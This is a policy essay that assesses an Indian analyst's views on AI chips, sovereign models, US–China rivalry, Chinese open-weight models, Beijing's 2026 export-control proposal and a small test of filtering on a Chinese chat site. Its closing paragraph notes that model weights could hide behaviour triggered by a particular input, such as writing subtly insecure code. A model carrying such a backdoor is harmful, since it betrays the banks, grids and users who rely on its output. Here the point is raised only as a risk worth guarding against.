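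The authors were probably right about demand in 2025, but their view that India could have bought all the chips it wanted for the next few years looks less certain now. When the rule came out, two of Reddy's colleagues asked in Technopolitik whether it would limit India to 50,000 advanced GPUs. By early 2026 the IndiaAI Mission's compute facility had 38,000 GPUs, all from American firms, according to Joshi. That is about three-quarters of 50,000, before counting private data centres. Some of the mission's GPUs may not have counted towards the limit, and companies could have applied for exemptions, but the cap might have started to restrict India's purchases within a couple of years.

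After the repeal, Reddy and his co-authors concluded that the government should reconsider its emphasis on buying GPUs, since Indian companies were free to get their own. But companies that are allowed to buy chips may not be able to afford them. In April 2026, Reddy and Reddy described a market in which rich companies reserve supplies years ahead while newcomers pay spot prices for whatever is left. They added that the West Asian war could weaken the rupee and make imported hardware more expensive. A government could respond by signing long-term contracts on behalf of universities and small firms. Reddy has not made this argument, but his evidence supports it better than it supports leaving everything to private buyers.

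India has other ways to get compute. In February 2026 the Emirati company G42 agreed to build an 8-exaflop supercomputer in India with its partners, using Emirati money and American chips, under Indian rules that keep the data in the country. Joshi calls this "managed interdependence", in which a country accepts that it depends on others but negotiates the terms. The approach is close to Reddy's and saves public money, but it does not reduce India's reliance on American chips.

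American controls have changed since the repeal but remain in place. Prasad, Reddy and Panicker predicted in *Fathoming America's plan to manage AI proliferation* that they would persist in other forms. ThePrint reports that by early 2026 Nvidia could sell its most capable exportable chip to China only under case-by-case licences and a volume cap, with 25% of every sale going to the US government. India has joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the AI supply chain among partners. Membership may make India's access to chips more secure, but it also makes that access depend more on good relations with Washington.

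In the May 2025 post, the authors also opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress that would require advanced chips to report their location. They objected even more to broader hardware controls, arguing that limits built into a chip would restrict harmless uses along with dangerous ones, while determined offenders might find ways around them. India has a further reason to object, because a GPU in Mumbai keeps working if its American maker stops selling to India, and remote controls could take that security away.

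### An Indian AI chip

Reddy has written fairly little about semiconductors. The Takshashila Institution runs a project on chips called Siliconpolitik, and the chip articles on its *Our Research* page are mainly by his colleagues Kotasthane and Goswami.

Reddy states his view most clearly in the joint post of May 2025. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had spoken of developing an Indian GPU by 2029. Reddy and his co-authors agreed that India had reason to build a basic capability in AI chips, since export controls would last. But they thought rapid progress highly unlikely, because India relies heavily on foreign software and machinery. How much help India gets from the United States and its allies will depend partly on what it can offer them.

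Reddy would prefer India to support open alternatives where a few companies dominate. The April 2026 brief proposes that India work with the European Union, Japan and South Korea to support RISC-V and replacements for CUDA, an approach the authors call "shared sovereignty". RISC-V would let Indian engineers design a processor without licensing an instruction set from Intel or Arm, but they would still need someone to make it. Kiran Gajendra, a network architect, notes in ThePrint that one Dutch company supplies the machines that etch advanced chips and that three companies make the memory. He advises starting with packaging, assembly and chips designed for Indian languages, and leaving the most advanced factories for later.

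The government has chosen a broader programme. In the Press Information Bureau's *India Semiconductor Mission 2.0* (2026), it promises to develop chipmaking equipment, materials and Indian designs, with ₹1,000 crore for 2026-27. The IndiaAI Mission will get the same amount, although chipmaking is a much more expensive industry.

### The case for sovereign models

In Business Today's *India’s ChatGPT obsession is no measure of AI success* (2026), Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan says India exports data and imports intelligence, much as it exported raw cotton and imported finished cloth under colonial rule. He says it could become a "digital colony". He has a commercial interest in saying so, but he identifies a gap in Reddy's argument. If millions of Indians use an American chatbot, AI has spread through the economy, but much of the income and expertise goes abroad. Downloading an open model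 reduces India's dependence on foreign providers but doesn't teach anyone in India how to train one.

Another argument for Sarvam is that the leading models serve some people poorly. The company set out to support all 22 of India's national languages, and its technology lets rural patients consult doctors through WhatsApp, according to Joshi. A guest on a Carnegie Endowment podcast argued that India needs both diffusion and frontier research to turn its own data into intelligence.

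Another argument for domestic capability is that India could lose access to all foreign AI. Takshashila's *Pathways* post recommends basic capability at every stage of the supply chain in case that happens, and predicts that the skills would compound over decades. This is the best reason to pay for an Indian model that performs worse than a free foreign one, but it justifies only enough spending to keep a capable team and some compute in the country.

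Reddy is closer to these advocates than his criticism of sovereignty suggests. He accepts Indian models where they perform better, and Reddy and Reddy credit the IndiaAI Mission with building "baseline domestic capabilities". They disagree mostly about how much of a small budget should go to models. Gajendra usefully suggests that any such support should have a firm end date. He recalls that India protected its industries for decades after independence and that they stopped improving. Reddy's plan for the government to buy AI applications should also have a firm end date, since a company with a guaranteed customer has little reason to improve its product.

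### How two of his assumptions have aged

In May 2025 Reddy and his co-authors wrote that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were "not a drastic step change" from their predecessors. They saw the focus shifting to agents and inferred that running models, which needs less advanced chips than training them, was becoming more important. They were right about the shift to agents, but it then brought a large change of its own.

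Reddy described that change in March 2026, when he wrote that Anthropic's Claude Code had transformed programming by letting practically anyone build working software from a plain-English description, and that the advantages of moving early were compounding. The Mythos model, his July example of a shock to governments, is further evidence against the May 2025 claim. Faster progress strengthens his case against trying to match the frontier, but it also makes it riskier to rely on models that lag behind, as he proposes. A farmer's pest app will work almost as well with last year's model, but an Indian software exporter might lose its customers if foreign rivals have much better tools.

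In the March post, Reddy also asserted that most frontier labs had "no viable path to profitability". A month later he was less certain. Reddy and Reddy reported that the largest cloud companies had raised $121 billion in new debt in 2025, but left open whether AI revenue would grow fast enough to cover the falling value of their equipment. In a July paper for the Takshashila Institution, Goswami also distinguishes whether AI works as a technology from whether today's investments pay off, and he expects the infrastructure to outlast the companies funding it. The more cautious view is easier to defend, because heavy borrowing shows that investors are taking a risk but not that they will lose money.

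Reddy's main argument holds even if the labs make money, since profitable rivals would be even harder for India to match. Whether the labs lose money matters more for the prices India should expect to pay. If investors were covering the labs' losses indefinitely, today's prices would be artificially low, and India would have a strong reason to fund alternatives before they rose. That reason weakens if the labs become profitable, but India would still depend on a handful of foreign suppliers.

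## How does he read the US–China contest and China's open-weight models?

Reddy doubts that the United States can keep advanced AI from China by restricting chips, and he thinks India should use Chinese open-weight models while it can. In August 2026, he and his colleagues forecast that China would start restricting these models in late 2028, but Beijing proposed restrictions only two months later.

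### A rivalry that companies lead

*The Logic of US-China AI Competition*, a post that the Takshashila Institution (2026) published in January, begins with the point that companies lead the development of frontier AI, whereas states led that of nuclear and space technology. These companies compete and collaborate across borders, and their interests often differ from those of their governments. For instance, a committee of the US House of Representatives found that Nvidia had given extensive technical help to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that nearly matched the best American ones at a fraction of the cost.

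Both governments have changed course repeatedly. Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to China, then allowed some again. Beijing barred its companies from using Nvidia's AI chips to help domestic chipmakers, then exempted ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Reddy thinks China is trying to build its own chip industry without falling behind in AI, and he expects it to keep balancing the two. He also thinks military AI is hard to restrict because it relies on much the same technology as civilian products. In his view, armies will be limited mainly by how well they organise themselves to use it.

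Reddy also claims in the post that the gains from current AI methods are levelling off. Like a similar claim he co-wrote in May 2025, this has held up poorly. If the most advanced models are still improving quickly, access to the best chips matters more than he assumes.

### What chip controls can do

DeepSeek trained R1 on 512 Nvidia H800s, which are less capable than the chips that American export controls kept out of China. In an August 2026 paper, Kotasthane and colleagues, including Reddy, argue that the controls forced DeepSeek to economise. R1's "mixture-of-experts" design uses only a fraction of the model's parameters for each query, which makes it cheaper to train and run.

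Part of Reddy's case against chip controls is that they are hard to enforce. In a joint post for the Takshashila Institution in May 2025, he noted that Washington had tightened its controls on China after chips were diverted, even as it repealed the AI Diffusion Framework. In January 2026 he added that data centres in Southeast Asia were serving Chinese customers. He saw the Dutch extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips as a firmer bottleneck, because China is barred from buying them. He and Pranay Kotasthane published a paper on the subject, *Narratives and Chokepoints in AI Geopolitics*, in October.

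Kotasthane goes further in his April 2026 brief for the Takshashila Institution, *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?*, which argues that the causal chain of "deny chips, deny AI" is broken. R1 supports a more modest conclusion, since it showed how much a lab could achieve with weaker American chips, but not that it could manage without them.

In November 2026 the United States moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026). Reddy had described this loophole in January. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* (2026) called the move a blow to Beijing's AI ambitions. Experts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) said it was reducing access to chips in the short term and giving China more reason to develop its own.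 Reddy was right that the controls have loopholes, but they can still slow a rival down.

### Five reasons to give a model away

Chinese open models went from 1.2% of usage in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later, according to a study by OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Kotasthane and colleagues estimate that training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 costs about $200 million. They offer five explanations for why companies spend so much on models they give away.

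Chinese labs spend much less than American ones. They build on each other's published models, and American companies and officials accuse several of them of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, estimates that Chinese companies spend less than a tenth as much on training as the top American companies and get models 90% to 95% as capable. The paper also cites DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 for R1, but that covers only the last stage of training, not the much more expensive base model.

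Open models also bring China prestige. The authors found no evidence that the state was behind DeepSeek's breakthrough, but they think Beijing learned from the worldwide reaction that open models could win influence. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping announced a 29-country body for AI cooperation and promised 5,000 training places for developing countries.

A third explanation is that free models hurt American rivals. A free model that is good enough for most commercial uses limits what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can charge, even if it is not the best. Lower revenue leaves American labs with less to spend on research.

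The paper also argues that China can absorb the losses. Capital controls keep household savings in state-dominated banks, which gives the state cheap money to invest. Provincial governments cover 20% to 50% of the cloud costs of training a model. By early 2026 Chinese developers had registered 820 language models, and the resulting price war pushed prices towards zero.

Finally, free models create demand for products that Chinese companies sell, such as cloud services and energy equipment. Alibaba's cloud revenue rose 34% year on year in the September 2025 quarter, partly because developers who built on its free Qwen models paid for its servers. Sharma (2026) gives a similar account in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* and compares the strategy to how Huawei sold telecom networks. But Stanford's AI institute, HAI, found it uncertain whether Chinese developers' business models would work in the long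 run.

Some of these explanations conflict, as the authors acknowledge. If training is cheap, labs need less state support. If the state is using open models to gain influence, their spread is deliberate policy, whereas the cheap-capital explanation describes a glut that nobody planned. The authors suggest that each explanation may be partly true and call the strategy "overdetermined", meaning that it has more reasons behind it than it needs. They infer that it should last. That inference is too confident, because explanations with conflicting premises cannot all fully support it.

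Two of the entrepreneurs they quote suggest another reason for doubt, which is that a lab that shares its models because it is behind has less reason to share once it catches up. Lee says Chinese companies share because they cannot win with closed models. In 2024 Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, said it would probably be irrational to open-source a leading model, and that companies that were behind might do so instead. Moonshot later published its Kimi models, and Yang said openness helped it find customers.

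### Is it really a shortage of chips?

Other analysts give more weight to scarce computing power. Serving a popular model takes far more chips than training it, so a lab that is short of chips can publish the weights and let others run the model. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that openness helps offset a compute deficit that leading Chinese AI founders estimate leaves China roughly two years behind the United States. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published a similar view, that open weights shift computing costs China cannot afford onto the countries that use them.

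Kotasthane and colleagues call this a myth. They report that Chinese cloud companies have spare capacity and that older chips can serve models well enough. Their stronger argument is that if scarcity were the main cause, the labs with the fewest chips would be the most open. Instead, Alibaba, which has China's largest cloud, has published the most, while smaller labs have often tried to keep their models closed. Meta also published its models, although it had vast computing power and faced no export controls.

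The comparison shows that chip scarcity does not explain why one lab is more open than another, but not that the whole industry would be as open if chips were plentiful. The evidence for spare capacity is also mixed. The paper reports that Chinese cloud providers have faced pressure to raise prices, which is at least as consistent with a shortage.

The launch of Kimi K3 is another problem for their view. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Scientific American. It published the weights later that month. The authors attribute a similar freeze at DeepSeek in January 2025 to poor planning for a sudden surge of users, which may also explain Moonshot's. But a shortage of computing capacity probably matters more to smaller labs than the authors acknowledge, and the American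 rule of November 2026 is likely to worsen it.

### When would Beijing restrict its models?

The authors used a causal loop diagram to work out when China would have reason to hold models back. They identified three thresholds, which they expected it to cross roughly in this order:

- **Consolidation.** Hundreds of labs shrink to between five and eight large companies, few enough for Beijing to coordinate. The authors thought this was under way.
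- **Lock-in.** Foreign developers come to depend on Chinese cloud services so heavily that they would stay and pay if the free models stopped. They expected this to take another 12 to 18 months.
- **Saturation.** American labs lose much of their pricing power, and developers outside China publish enough good models to keep prices low. China then gains little from further free releases. The authors were least sure about the timing of this one.

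Even then, Beijing's leverage would depend on how quickly others could replace its models. China would lose users if replacement took a few months, but if it took 12 to 18 months, Beijing could bargain with countries that had built on Chinese technology. The authors expected graduated restrictions rather than a ban. Labs might publish weights six months after commercial release, for example, or need licences to export the most capable models. They thought such measures were most likely to "begin appearing in late 2028".

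The paper itself cites evidence that restrictions might come sooner. In July, the Financial Times reported that Chinese regulators were asking AI companies whether foreigners should still be able to download model weights freely. Six days after the paper came out, Cheung and Wang wrote that Beijing was already moving towards a tiered system in which basic models would be free, frontier models would undergo security reviews and the most sensitive ones would be confined to China.

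### The October proposal

On 16 October 2026, ten weeks after the paper, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). They would also ban exports of AI that generates malicious code and restrict exports of tools that find software vulnerabilities, EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports.

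The exemptions are broad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would not cover technology that is already public or access through websites, apps or APIs (the connections that let other software use a model). Open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The public could comment until 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the ministry described the changes as routine and not directed at any country.

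Chinese labs were still releasing open-weight models in October, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to publish models openly and license them abroad.

Reddy responded quickly to the order. On 18 October, the Takshashila Institution published his post on what it does and what it means for India, and two days later The Indian Express ran his article "China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall". The headline fits the proposal well because a registration system would let releases continue while giving officials a way to stop a particular model later. They could not, however, recall weights that people had already downloaded.

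The proposal largely matches the form predicted in the August paper. It controls the transfer of weights and leaves online services alone, although the training data or a dangerous use triggers the controls, rather than a model's size. The forecast date was wrong by about two years, because a registration duty counts as a graduated restriction even if officials approve most applications.

The proposal also weakens the reasoning behind the date. Beijing acted when only the first threshold was within reach, and the commerce ministry explained the controls partly as a way to stop AI from threatening critical infrastructure. The paper's diagram included pressure from national security, but the thresholds mostly concern commercial advantage, and a government that fears cyberattacks has no reason to wait until foreign developers depend on Alibaba's cloud.

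In the paper's defence, China has not yet withheld a leading open model. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have predicted an end to open releases since R1 appeared, but the releases have continued. Reddy and Kotasthane were suitably cautious in The Hindu on 16 September, a month before the announcement, under the headline "China's open AI advantage may not last forever".

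### A small test of censorship

Foreign users might also worry that Chinese models carry Chinese censorship with them. In *Where Censorship Lives On Chinese Open Weight AI Models*, Reddy (2026) tested this in July with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. He asked it three questions on Z.ai's chat site, then used OpenRouter to ask the same questions of copies that companies were running outside China.

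| Question | Z.ai's own site | Hosts outside China |
|---|---|---|
| Was June 4th 1989 a massacre? | A blank response | Yes, with a range of estimates of the deaths |
| Is Taiwan a country? | A "Content Security Warning" | An analysis of its legal and practical status |
| What are your strongest criticisms of the current Chinese leadership? | A paragraph of state messaging | A detailed critique, covering Xinjiang and Hong Kong among other subjects |

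Reddy concludes that the censorship is probably applied by the service around the model and not built into its weights. The site seemed to block one question before the model answered, delete one answer afterwards and replace another with an approved message. He argues that this fits Chinese regulation, because rules from 2023 require a security assessment before a company offers a generative AI service to the public in China. He thinks Beijing is unlikely to require censorship in the weights, since that would make Chinese models less competitive abroad.

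He ran each question only once on each route and calls the results "indicative rather than conclusive", because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The contrast across all three questions is still good evidence of filtering on Z.ai's site, but it is weaker evidence that the weights contain no political bias, since he tried only three questions, all in English.

He goes too far in extending the finding to Chinese open-weight models in general. Stanford HAI describes a wide range of developers, who may not all train their models the same way. In 2025, users of DeepSeek's app saw answers begin to appear and then vanish, which suggests a filter like Z.ai's. But researchers who ran a DeepSeek model on their own computers found that it still refused some politically sensitive questions. A company choosing a Chinese model would therefore have to test that particular model.

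### What India should do

Reddy and Kotasthane argued in the Hindustan Times in July that the cheaper Chinese option might also be the more sovereign one. Their article, also published in ChinaTechNews as *Let's make China work for us, securely* (2026), compares two kinds of dependence. When an Indian bank or ministry uses Claude or ChatGPT, a company under American jurisdiction processes every query. An open-weight model, whoever made it, can run on hardware in India.

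American policy has since strengthened, or at least illustrated, their case. IAPP cites a Politico report that the US government abruptly ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its latest models, then reversed the order. That episode is much more direct evidence of the danger than the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which concerned military use.

Chinese models are also attractive because of their price. *印度要搞自主AI* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese account of the July article, compares what developers in India pay per million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes). Microsoft charged between $0.19 and $1.74 for text sent to the DeepSeek models it hosts in southern India, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 models cost $5 to $12. According to the same account, Reddy and Kotasthane want India to improve its ability to adapt, evaluate and test models while the Chinese ones are still available. They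 also want India to stay on good terms with Washington, even when provoked, to protect its supply of chips.

The August paper similarly advises India to use models from several countries and build strength in a few areas, namely applications, data, the design of chips that run AI on local devices, and adapting models to particular fields. It adds that if China restricted its models, labs elsewhere would probably take over. That is more reassuring than the authors' own analysis supports, since they had called the speed of replacement hard to estimate, so the July advice to learn quickly is safer.

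In *China Touts AI Clout, But Its Openness Won't Last* (Takshashila Institution, 2026), Kotasthane also recommends avoiding dependence on Chinese AI chips. Running Chinese models on other hardware would also let India escape the lock-in that the August paper describes, because Alibaba's cloud earns nothing from a model that an Indian company runs itself.

In *Distillation Under TRUST*, Thakker (2026) proposes that India rely more on the United States. American and Indian developers would work together on distilled models under TRUST, a technology partnership between the two governments, to prevent Chinese models from having the dominant influence on AI worldwide. India could accept this proposal and still follow Reddy's advice if it did not have to give up Chinese models in return.

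Reddy also sees a business opportunity for Indian companies in hosting Chinese models for foreign firms that want the capability but will not use Chinese servers. In November 2026 Sarvam announced a similar service for running open-weight models, several of them Chinese. Critics questioned whether a company with subsidised access to GPUs should build a business on foreign models. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, call such questions legitimate but think the policies that shaped Sarvam's choice matter more. The government could reasonably ask Sarvam to pay market prices for any GPUs it uses to host other companies' models. Reddy hopes India could act as a neutral party between the US and China, but that will be difficult while its data centres run on American chips.

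Hosting a model in India does not make the model safe. Reddy points out that its weights could contain hidden behaviour, such as writing subtly insecure code, that a particular input triggers. He considers this a bigger practical concern than censorship for most users, but his experiment did not test for it. He adds that the risk is not unique to Chinese labs, but that nobody can prove such behaviour is absent when the training data is secret. The danger is small when a model translates advice about crop pests and much greater when it writes software for a bank or a power grid.
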